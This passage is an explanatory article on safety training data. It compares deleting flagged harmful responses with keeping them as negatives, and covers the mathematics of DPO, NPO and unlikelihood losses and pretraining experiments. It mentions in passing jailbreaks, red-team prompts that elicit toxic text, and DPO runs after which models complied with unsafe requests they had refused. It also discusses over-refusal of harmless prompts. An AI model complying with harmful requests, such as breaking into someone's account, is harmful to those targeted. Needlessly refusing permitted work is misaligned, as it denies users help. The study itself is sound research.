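# Harmful examples in preference and fine-tuning data: keeping them as negatives or removing them

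## What can be done with a flagged response

Developers first pretrain a large language model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, by training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. They then fine-tune it on far smaller sets of prompts and responses to make it an assistant. Harmful text turns up at both stages, including abuse, instructions for crimes, and dangerous advice. Developers use annotators and automatic classifiers to find it. Many delete it, while others keep harmful responses as examples of what the model should not produce. Which approach produces the safer model depends on how the developer keeps the text and on what "safer" means.

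### A prompt with two responses

*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes two models' responses to a question about how to find an ex-boyfriend's Facebook login. The first gave five steps for resetting his password through Facebook's forgotten-account link, using his email address or phone number. The second declined, warned that entering someone's account without permission could breach their privacy, and suggested going through mutual friends or family instead. Suppose a developer has both responses and a classifier has flagged the first.

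A response is usually flagged when its score passes a threshold. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two common tools. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns scores for toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and four other properties. OpenAI's Moderation API flags a text when its score in any harm category passes a preset threshold. In this literature, "toxicity" generally means a score of this kind, which estimates how abusive or offensive a text is.

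The Facebook answer would probably get a low toxicity score because its wording is polite. The harm comes from the answer together with the question, so Ji and colleagues had more than 70 crowdworkers judge each pair as a unit, and accepted a pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The workers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label about 82% of the time, so human flags are noisy too. A follow-up dataset by Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), *PKU-SafeRLHF*, combined human and AI annotation and graded harm as minor, moderate or severe, which a plain flag does not record.

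### Six options

The developer can leave the flagged response in the data as a positive target. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt and raises the probability of the stored response, token by token. It has no way to mark a response as good or bad, so the model becomes more likely to give the five steps to anyone with a similar question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, reject harmful pairs as safety targets for this reason, but developers who fine-tune on uncleaned data may still use them as targets. One dataset in the paper's tests recreates this situation by mixing 90,000 ordinary instruction pairs with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its failures.

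Deletion, or filtering, removes the response before training. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, divide such methods into a function that assigns each text a number and a rule that uses the number to decide whether to keep it. With the five steps gone, training pushes the model neither toward them nor away from them. Its answer to the Facebook question then depends on the rest of its training, which may well include help pages about forgotten passwords. Deletion can mean dropping the whole record, or dropping only the harmful answer and still training on the safe one, which teaches the model something about this prompt. This ambiguity affects every comparison with deletion. Harmful data can also be useful outside the training set, and Chen and colleagues would use it to train a separate detector or to test the finished model.

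Rewriting replaces the flagged text with other text, which in fine-tuning is often a refusal of the request. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses harmful prompts from two public datasets and replaces each harmful answer with one of eight fixed refusals. For the Facebook prompt, a model would learn from a fixed refusal to say that it cannot help, but the refusal would not mention privacy or mutual friends.

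Pretraining offers more options. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had a language model rephrase harmful web pages to explain the harm. A page selling a postcard as a memento of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues where someone asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses and says why. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) describes a variant that also keeps the original, with each record holding a prompt, a harmful response and a correction. The harmful response goes into the model's input, and training raises the probability of the correction only.

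The fourth option keeps the five steps in the data as a positive target but labels them. In conditional training, the developer puts one marker on bad text and another on good text, then later generates under the good marker. Maini and colleagues insert a tag for potentially unsafe content into harmful passages, and at generation time steer away from continuations that make the tag likely. Inoculation prompting does something similar in ordinary language, with a prompt that explicitly asks for the bad response during training and omits that request in use. In every version, training makes the five steps more probable, and the developer hopes this happens only where the label is present.

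The developer can also penalise the response on its own, so that each update makes the five steps less probable after the Facebook prompt. Unlikelihood training does this by adding a loss term for marked tokens. Chen and colleagues describe a related correction that pushes the model away from harmful responses while a separate term pulls it toward safe ones. The separate term matters because the probability that a penalty takes from the five steps has to go to some other text, which may be the safe answer or gibberish.

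Finally, the flagged response can serve as the rejected half of a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives the standard safety version, in which the safe response is chosen and the unsafe one is rejected. DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. Training rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the safe and unsafe responses than the reference model has, and that gap can widen while both responses become less probable.

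Developers choose rejected responses in different ways. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a judge model to score four answers to each prompt. The best answer became the chosen response and the worst became the rejected one, even if it wasn't harmful. For safety prompts, the team used a pair only if the best answer scored above 3 and led by at least 1 point. *SAFER* (2025) was stricter and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to keep only pairs with a safe chosen response and a harmful rejected one. This cut a well-known preference dataset from 161,000 pairs to 1,300.

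The chosen response in a preference pair also affects the result. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the video company Bilibili always used the fine-tuned model's own answer as the rejected response, but compared two kinds of chosen response. Training toward human-written refusals, to which the model assigned low probability, inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose earlier abilities. Using on-policy refusals, which the model in training generated when instructed to refuse, avoided both problems. Researchers therefore have to rule out this sort of effect from the safe response before attributing a result to the harmful one.

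Preference pairs can be used only in fine-tuning, because the web pages used in pretraining come without a prompt or an alternative answer. The other five options can be used at either stage. A result from pretraining, where the model acquires most of its knowledge, may not hold in fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples adjust a model already trained on web pages.

### What each side predicts

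The main argument for keeping flagged responses is that pairing them with safe answers shows the model what to avoid as well as how to decline. Li and colleagues say that this contrast teaches the model which categories of request warrant refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, similarly argues that SFT teaches a model how to refuse, while DPO teaches it when to refuse. After DPO, the Hausa models refused every harmful test prompt, and false refusals of harmless prompts fell to 11%.

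Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is the natural place to look for a badly learned boundary. The Hausa models improved, but raters' scores put 94–95% of their refusals in the low-quality band. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports the same tradeoff. SFT alone produced fluent text with small safety gains, while DPO alone produced safer but worse text.

If the boundary claim is right, a model trained on pairs should refuse fewer harmless prompts than a model trained only on the safe answers from those pairs, when both refuse harmful prompts at the same rate.

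A second argument against deletion is that it wastes data. Maini and colleagues worry that a model trained without harmful text will also miss history and science, and they give the Holocaust as an example. Zhao and colleagues object to filtering preference pairs on similar grounds, although they are concerned with pairs the model understands unevenly rather than harmful ones. If this argument is right, a model trained on filtered data should do worse on ordinary benchmarks, or on harmless questions related to a harmful topic.

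Removing harmful responses from fine-tuning data may not lose much. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training examples, which was often enough for the model to respond safely to around 95% of toxic prompts. This method requires harmful prompts but not harmful responses.

The remaining argument for keeping flagged responses is that a model trained on harmful text should be better at telling it from harmless text. Developers can test this by asking models trained with and without such text to classify responses. But a developer who only needs a detector can train a separate model, as Chen and colleagues suggest, and leave the harmful text out of the training data for the model that talks to users.

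One objection to keeping harmful examples is that the model may learn their content. This concern is strongest for labelled text, where training raises the probability of the harmful words. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) concludes that material framed with a warning against a behaviour should be treated in training as a positive example of it. Preference training raises a different concern, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites findings that DPO teaches the model to bypass harmful behaviours from pretraining but leaves them in place. Researchers can test for hidden content by dropping the label, trying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), or fine-tuning the model a little further, then checking whether it produces the harmful text more easily than a model that never trained on it.

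Flags can also be wrong. In PKU-SafeRLHF, for instance, an AI judge used by Kumar and colleagues classed 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. A wrong flag does more harm under some options than others. If the classifier flags a good answer about recovering one's own Facebook account, deleting the answer loses one example, whereas using it as a negative trains the model away from it. Deliberately mislabelling a known share of a dataset and training on it under each option would show how large the difference is.

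Training on negatives can also make a model less safe when the labels are correct. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) lists unsafe prompts for which a model first generated two refusals but complied after DPO. This happened without any harmful responses, so the cause was the training method rather than exposure to harmful text. A simple check is to measure the probability of the safe answer and the rate of compliance before and after training.

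### Three different aims

A developer might want a model that does not produce offensive text, one that refuses dangerous requests, or one that lacks dangerous knowledge. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish these goals.

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) distinguishes the first two. Work on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user who wants harmful information, which the model should not supply. Offensive text can appear even when the user has no ill intent, such as in the middle of a story. Refusing to write the story would be a poor remedy because the user wants the story without the slur. A low toxicity score is therefore little evidence of whether a model will help someone get into an ex-boyfriend's account.

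A model can refuse to explain something it knows. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language are separate problems, partly because the model represents them differently. It cites evidence that the places where a model stores facts stay largely stable through later training, while the internal directions associated with refusal change substantially. It also says that existing methods for removing hazardous knowledge after a model has learned it can be shallow or reversible.

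The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then uses up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning to try to restore the missing capability. This is a much harder test than counting how often a model refuses dangerous questions.

Only the second aim applies to the Facebook prompt. The five steps contain nothing offensive, and they reveal no secret, because Facebook itself shows users how to reset a password. A flagged recipe for a nerve agent would be different, because using it as a negative example means putting the recipe into the training data. Developers can pursue the aims at different stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining corpus, then using SFT and reinforcement learning to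 train a separate safety model on the principles the final model should follow. The team combined that model's behaviour with a more capable model's through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others.

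## What lowering a response's probability does to a model

Two of the six options, the standalone penalty and the rejected half of a preference pair, lower the probability of a flagged response. The developer decides how hard training pushes that probability down and when that push weakens, but which responses become more likely instead depends largely on the model.

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Training computes a loss, a number that is lower when the model does what the developer wants, and uses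 the gradient of the loss, written ∇, to adjust the model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss.

### Four losses

In the formulas below, π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y given a prompt, and π₀(y) is the probability that the frozen reference model assigns to it. The chosen response is y⁺ and the flagged one is y⁻. Each formula gives the loss for one example, and training averages these losses over the dataset.

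SFT minimises −log π(y⁺). The bluntest way to penalise a flagged response is to apply the same loss to y⁻ with the sign reversed:

L = log π(y⁻)

This is called gradient ascent because training increases the usual loss instead of reducing it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied it for unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. They found that it leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, because log π(y⁻) has no lower limit and the push on the scores stays at full strength even when the response's probability is near zero. In one test, the model had to forget two of 200 fictitious authors. It came closest to matching a model retrained without those authors at the sixth step, and then the match got sharply worse. In longer runs, the model produced gibberish and lost its usefulness on other tasks.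 Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

Unlikelihood training does have a floor. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, penalise an unwanted token c with the term −log(1 − p(c)), which shrinks to zero as the token's probability does. They add it to the ordinary loss for the correct next token x, with a constant α to set its strength:

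L = −α log(1 − p(c)) − log p(x)

They were trying to reduce repetition rather than harm. When a standard model always picked its most probable next token, 43% of the short phrases in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text, so they treated words that had already appeared as the unwanted tokens.

The penalty term pushes the scores in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by p/(1 − p), the odds of the unwanted token. A token with probability 0.5 gets the same push as under gradient ascent, and one with probability 0.01 gets about a hundredth of it, so training has little effect on tokens that the model would rarely produce anyway. The loss works token by token, which is a drawback for harmful text. Most of the words in a set of password-reset steps are ordinary, and somebody has to decide which ones to mark as unwanted.

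Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues propose as a replacement for gradient ascent, penalises the whole response and measures its progress against the reference model:

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

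W = 2π(y⁻)^β / (π(y⁻)^β + π₀(y⁻)^β)

The weight is 1 at the start, when both models give the response the same probability, and falls as the response becomes less likely than under the reference model. With β at 0.1, a drop of 20 in the response's log-probability cuts the weight to 0.24, and a drop of 50 to about 0.01. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

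Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof covers two-class logistic regression with no more examples than dimensions and little overlap between examples. Their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter chat model are consistent with it. NPO therefore greatly slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. With an added loss term for text the model should retain, NPO produced fluent answers that followed the old template but got the facts wrong. That is a good result when the target is a fictitious author's biography, but an odd one for a harmful request, because a fluent wrong answer is not a refusal.

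DPO adds the chosen response. The loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived is:

L = −log σ(m), where m = β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

The margin m records how much further apart the two responses are than they were in the reference model. (Deleting the y⁺ term gives NPO, up to a constant factor.) The gradient splits into two parts with a shared weight:

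∇L = −βσ(−m) × [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

Training steps against the gradient, so the y⁺ part raises the chosen response's probability just as SFT would, and the y⁻ part lowers the rejected response's probability just as gradient ascent would. The weight βσ(−m) starts at β/2, because the margin is zero while the model still matches its reference, and shrinks as the margin grows. With β at 0.1, the weight is about a quarter of its starting value once the log-probability gap between the two responses has widened by 20. If training on other pairs makes the margin negative, the weight rises above β/2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

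| Loss | Multiplier on the downward push | The push fades when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | never |
| Unlikelihood, per token | αp/(1 − p) | the token is already rare |
| NPO | 2π(y⁻)^β / (π(y⁻)^β + π₀(y⁻)^β) | the response is much rarer than in the reference model |
| DPO | βσ(−m) | the gap between the two responses is much wider than in the reference model |

Only the unlikelihood multiplier depends on the absolute probability of the unwanted text. NPO and DPO start every flagged response at the same weight, even one the model would almost never have written.

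### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a cautious model has four possible replies to the question about the ex-boyfriend's Facebook login. It refuses with probability 0.60, gives harmful answer A (the reset steps) with probability 0.25, gives harmful answer B (such as how to guess his password) with probability 0.10, and says something else with probability 0.05. A compliant model has the same four replies but prefers B, with probabilities of 0.20 for refusal, 0.15 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.05 for other replies. Each reply has its own independent score, and the developer lowers A's probability in each model by taking one gradient-ascent step of size 1 on the loss for A.

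The step lowers A's score by one minus A's probability and raises every other reply's score by that reply's own probability. In the cautious model, A's score falls by 0.75, while the refusal's rises by 0.60, B's by 0.10 and the rest by 0.05. The new probabilities, rounded here to two places, come from multiplying each old probability by e to the power of the change in its score, then rescaling them all to sum to one.

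| Reply | Cautious model, before | After | Compliant model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The penalty lowered the probability of A in both models. In the cautious model, the freed probability went to the refusal. In the compliant model, it went to B, the refusal became less probable, and the total probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.75 to 0.80. A penalty doesn't specify which response should become more probable, so the freed probability goes to whichever other response was already most probable.

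*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. It proves that a single penalty step on a softmax model always lowers the probability of the penalised option and always raises that of the most probable remaining option. Whether the other options rise or fall depends on the shape of the distribution. If all options start out equally probable, the remaining ones share the gain equally. If one option dominates, as is usual in a pretrained model, nearly all the rest fall along with the penalised one.

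The effect is worst when the penalised option was already improbable. If the compliant model instead gives A a probability of only 0.001, the refusal 0.249, B 0.70 and other replies 0.05, the same step raises B to 0.79 and lowers the refusal to 0.18. B's gain comes mostly from the refusal because A had almost no probability to lose. Every other response's score still rises by that response's own probability, which sharpens the whole distribution however improbable A was. Unlikelihood training would multiply the step by about 0.001 and leave the model practically unchanged.

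This matters for flagged responses because many of them come from other models or from people, and the model in training may assign them very low probability. DPO's fading weight gives limited protection because it tracks the margin. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports the same problem with "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. According to the study, the weight often fails to suppress their effect fully, and the remaining effect destabilises training.

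Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from existing datasets. During training, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrasings of both all became less probable. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than SFT raises the log-probability of the chosen response itself. The top-ranked tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

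Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO starts to lower their probability. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. With general preference data, this looks like an improvement that takes little extra training. With flagged responses, however, it means training the model to give the harmful answers and then relying on DPO to reverse that training, and the comparisons measured overall preference, not harm. Sampling the rejected responses from the model itself is a safer way to avoid very improbable negatives, but it works only if the model still produces harmful answers.

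The proof assumes a logistic regression with fixed features and a single training step that applies only the penalty. To extend the argument to language models, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one training example on others stays fairly stable during training, which they checked in experiments. They left the interaction between the penalty and the upward push on the chosen response to later work.

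In the four-reply example, adding a chosen response corrects most of what went wrong with the penalty alone. Suppose we train the original compliant model on a pair with the refusal chosen and A rejected, setting DPO's weight to 1 for comparison. Because both responses follow the same prompt, the terms that sharpened the distribution cancel. The refusal's score rises by 1, A's falls by 1 and the others don't change. The refusal's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.44, while A's falls to 0.04 and B's falls to 0.48.

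However, deleting A and running SFT on the refusal alone lowers the total probability of a harmful answer slightly more. One step of the same size takes the refusal to 0.47, A to 0.14 and B to 0.35, which leaves a 0.48 probability of some harmful answer, against 0.52 with the pair. SFT takes probability from every alternative, most of all from the most likely one, whereas the pair takes it mainly from A. The pair is therefore the better choice if A is the answer the developer most needs to suppress. If A is just one example of a large family of harmful answers, the pair's advantage depends on the penalty spreading from A to similar answers, which can't happen in this example because each reply has an independent score.

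### When the chosen response falls as well

The chosen response in a preference pair often loses probability during DPO. If a model's scores for different responses were independent, training on a pair with the same prompt could only raise the chosen response's probability, but real models' scores are not independent. *Unintentional Unalignment* defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss improves. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

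The simplest demonstration uses single-token answers. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first ran one pass of SFT on the preferred answers, then trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" likewise raised the probability of "No" and "Never". Training for "Yes" over "No" also lowered the probability of "Yes", but that probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes", which is harmless.

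These results rule out several earlier explanations, such as long responses or conflicts between training examples, because there was only one example and it was one token long. The explanation that Razin and colleagues offer is geometric. The model condenses the prompt into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Every token z in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, W(z), and its score is the inner product ⟨W(z), h⟩, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Training on a pair moves h in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻). Since h feeds into every score, tokens that appear nowhere in the pair move as well. The log-probability of another token z changes in proportion to

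⟨W(z), W(y⁺) − W(y⁻)⟩

plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens.

A made-up example with one number per token shows how this can favour "Yes". The tokens lie on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and the more emphatic "Never" at −1.5. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +0.5, so the step moves h by 0.5 toward agreement. The score of "Yes" rises by 0.5, that of "No" falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" falls by 0.75. If the model began with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", it ends with about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.03. The score gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, but the model is now more than twice as likely to say "Yes". The same thing can happen with real token vectors, which have thousands of dimensions, because subtracting two similar vectors cancels what they share, and the remainder may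 point in a direction unrelated to the chosen answer.

In the single-token theorem, the chosen token loses probability faster when ⟨W(y⁺), W(y⁻)⟩ is large, meaning the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. It also loses probability faster when the vectors of other probable tokens align with the difference between those two vectors.

For longer responses the hidden embeddings matter as well, because the model computes a new one at every position. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score of a pair is

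CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term measures how much the two responses overlap inside the model, and so how much penalizing the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The subtracted term is the chosen response's overlap with itself, which represents the upward push on its probability. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The full theorem weights each pair of positions by its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because they were mostly positive in practice, so the score only approximates the theorem.

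The CHES score predicts well which preference pairs will lower the probability of the chosen response in training. "Unintentional Unalignment" ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. On one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores showed larger falls in the log-probability of the chosen responses for every model tested, while in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only the final embeddings predicted the falls. The raw CHES score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer, so the paper normalised it by length for safety data.

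The analysis makes fairly strong assumptions. It treats hidden embeddings as free parameters that training can change directly, although a real model computes them through many shared layers. It also assumes infinitely small training steps, and its main theorems cover only a single training pair. In an extension to larger datasets, a chosen response's probability falls further if the same response is also rejected for other prompts. This could easily happen to a stock refusal if the dataset rejects it as an answer to harmless questions.

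For safety data, the score gives developers some reason to keep flagged responses. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so pairing a harmful answer with a refusal should cause less displacement. Razin and colleagues reported a drop in refusals after DPO on a dataset in which most pairs consisted of two refusals. When they used human-labelled responses from a range of other models, the chosen responses became more probable.

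A harmful answer written by another model is unlike a refusal, so the pair should have a low CHES score. But the answer may also be very improbable under the model being trained, which makes squeezing stronger. If that model already refuses such prompts, squeezing would mostly benefit the refusal, and the two accounts agree that the pair is fairly safe. They disagree if the model mostly complies, because squeezing would then favour whichever harmful answer the model is already most likely to give. A developer can measure both the CHES score and the answer's probability before training, since each needs only one pass of the model over the dataset.

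### From single steps to whole training runs

Both theories describe what one small step does to a model in a given state, but a fine-tuning run has hundreds or thousands of steps, each of which changes the model that the next one acts on. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept the squeezing account for a penalty on its own but object to extending it to DPO, because the upward push on chosen responses may cancel or redirect the penalty's effect as training goes on. Curves of rising and falling probabilities, such as those of Ren and Sutherland, cannot show whether this happens, because they show only the combined result of the penalty and the upward push.

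Their alternative, endpoint probing, works backwards from the finished model. They give the final model prompts that it did not train on and record its answers, which they call endpoints. They then return to checkpoints saved during training and calculate, for each, whether the next update would make those final answers more probable. If E is the average of −log π over the endpoints and L is the loss under study, the score is the inner product of two gradients:

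δ = ∇E · ∇L

The score is positive when a gradient step on L moves the model toward its eventual answers and negative when the step moves it away from them. Because gradients add, Wang and colleagues can score the chosen and rejected halves of the DPO gradient separately at the same checkpoint.

With NPO, which only applies a penalty, the score stayed positive across the checkpoints of a 70-step unlearning run on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Although training gave the model no answers to imitate, it kept moving toward the same ones. So the one-step account holds over time when training uses only a penalty.

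With DPO, by contrast, the chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final answers on held-out prompts from the same dataset as the training pairs, and the rejected ones had no clear effect of that kind. On prompts from another dataset, the chosen responses moved the model toward its final answers early in training while the rejected ones counteracted this. Later in training, these effects reversed. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-2.8B and a similar one in Qwen3-1.7B.

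When part of the loss has a negative score, its pull in the opposite direction seems to act as a useful restraint. The rejected half has a negative score early in training, and the chosen half has one late in training. Removing either half during that period, in separate runs, lowered the rate at which an AI judge preferred the model's answers. A version of DPO that gradually shifts its weight from the chosen half to the rejected half also beat standard DPO, including on an 8-billion-parameter model.

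The method's score is a first-order approximation that assumes small steps and a smooth loss, although it matched the measured effect of single updates almost perfectly in the paper's checks. More importantly, the endpoints are the final model's own answers, so a positive score shows that an update moved the model toward an answer, not that the answer was good or safe. The prompts from the other dataset were also ordinary requests for help, somewhat unfamiliar in form but not harmful.

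If the pattern carries over to safety training, keeping flagged responses as negatives would help little on prompts that resemble the training data, where the chosen refusals already account for most of the benefit. It would help more on unfamiliar prompts, which is where jailbreaks succeed. This help would also appear late in training, so a short DPO run could make the rejected responses look useless. Reinforcement learning seems to work differently. With PPO and GRPO, two methods that score the model's own responses during training, Wang and colleagues found that the penalty on low-scoring responses worked against the final answers throughout. They interpret this as keeping the model exploring alternatives. A result about negative examples in DPO may therefore not hold for a developer who penalises the same responses through a reward.

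## Pretraining experiments that compare deletion with retention

In pretraining, researchers can train several models from scratch on the same corpus and vary only how they handle the flagged text. Fine-tuning experiments can't isolate the effect of that choice as well, because the model has already been trained on an unknown amount of harmful text. Pretraining is expensive, so the models in these experiments are small. Most of the experiments also concern offensive language, so their results apply more to toxicity than to refusing dangerous requests.

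### Six objectives on one corpus

The most direct comparison is in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. The experiments covered three kinds of unwanted text. For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify scored every sentence in documents from the Pile, a public mix of web pages, books, papers and code. For personal data, a detector counted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details in the same kind of documents. For badly styled code, a style checker counted violations of PEP8, Python's style guide, in 1.5 million Python files. These violations are harmless, but they make a useful test case because the checker's flags are nearly always right.

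A baseline model learned to predict all the text in the ordinary way. Filtering dropped every document whose average score did not meet a threshold, then repeated the remaining documents until the model had trained on the full token budget. Conditional training put its "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code. Unlikelihood training raised the probability of good sentences as usual and penalized each token in bad ones.

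The other two methods trained on every sentence but gave better ones more weight. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a sentence's log-probability in the objective by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's score (higher is better) and β is a constant. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the model's predicted score at that point from R. Neither weight can be negative, so both methods still raise the probability of bad sentences, but less strongly than that of good ones.

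Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with the same tools that had scored the training data. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for standard training and 0.0011 for conditional training. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat conditional training on PEP8. Unlikelihood training cut toxicity substantially but barely reduced personal data or style violations, and the two weighted methods improved little on standard training. Testing with the same classifier makes every method that trained on its scores look better than it is, because a model can learn the classifier's errors. This bias matters less when comparing filtering with conditional training, since both relied on the classifier.

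The case against filtering in this experiment rests mostly on capability, which Korbak and colleagues estimated from each model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. They sampled N texts from GPT-3 and computed

KL ≈ (1/N) Σ log(p(x)/π(x))

where p(x) is the probability of text x under GPT-3 and π(x) its probability under the small model. For code they used a version of Codex instead. Filtering paid the largest penalty of any method on personal data and on PEP8.

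However, as Korbak and colleagues point out, this measure favours standard training because GPT-3 was trained that way. A model that has learned to avoid email addresses will diverge from GPT-3 by design. On code, the penalty also did not appear in programming tests. When models had 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, filtering was the only method that closed the gap with standard training.

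Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks. This tests what a model has learned rather than what it tends to write.

| Method | What training does with flagged text | GLUE average, toxicity | GLUE average, personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | predicts it like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | predicts it after a "bad" marker | 71.4 | 72.5 |
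| Filtering | drops the whole document | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | lowers the probability of its tokens | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | predicts it with less weight | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | predicts it with less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

An untrained network scored 53.4 after the same fine-tuning. Filtering trailed conditional training by 0.4 points on toxicity and 1.1 on personal data, while repeat runs of the same model typically varied by half a point to a point. So filtering did only slightly worse here, even though it deleted whole documents, including their harmless sentences, whereas conditional and unlikelihood training worked sentence by sentence.

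Unlikelihood training is the only one of the six methods that uses flagged text as a negative example, with mixed results. Korbak and colleagues had another model write prompts to elicit bad text over ten rounds, building on the prompts that worked best. The worst prompt they list for the standard model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96. The figure was 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood training. But unlikelihood training was the least robust method on personal data. The unlikelihood model trained to avoid toxicity was also very bad at predicting the last word of a passage, while the one trained to avoid personal data matched standard training.

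The settings may explain this result. For toxicity, training penalised any sentence with a Detoxify score above about 0.0008, meaning the classifier gave it more than a 0.08% chance of being toxic. Many of those sentences were probably harmless, and even a toxic sentence consists mostly of ordinary words. Conditional training used a slightly stricter cutoff but suffered far less, because the model still learns English from a harmless sentence marked "bad".

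A different reason may explain why the penalty had little effect on personal data. The penalty barely affects tokens to which the model already assigns a low probability, and a model can rarely predict the next token of a stranger's email address. Swear words are fewer and easier to predict, so the penalty affects them more.

### Recognising what the filter removed

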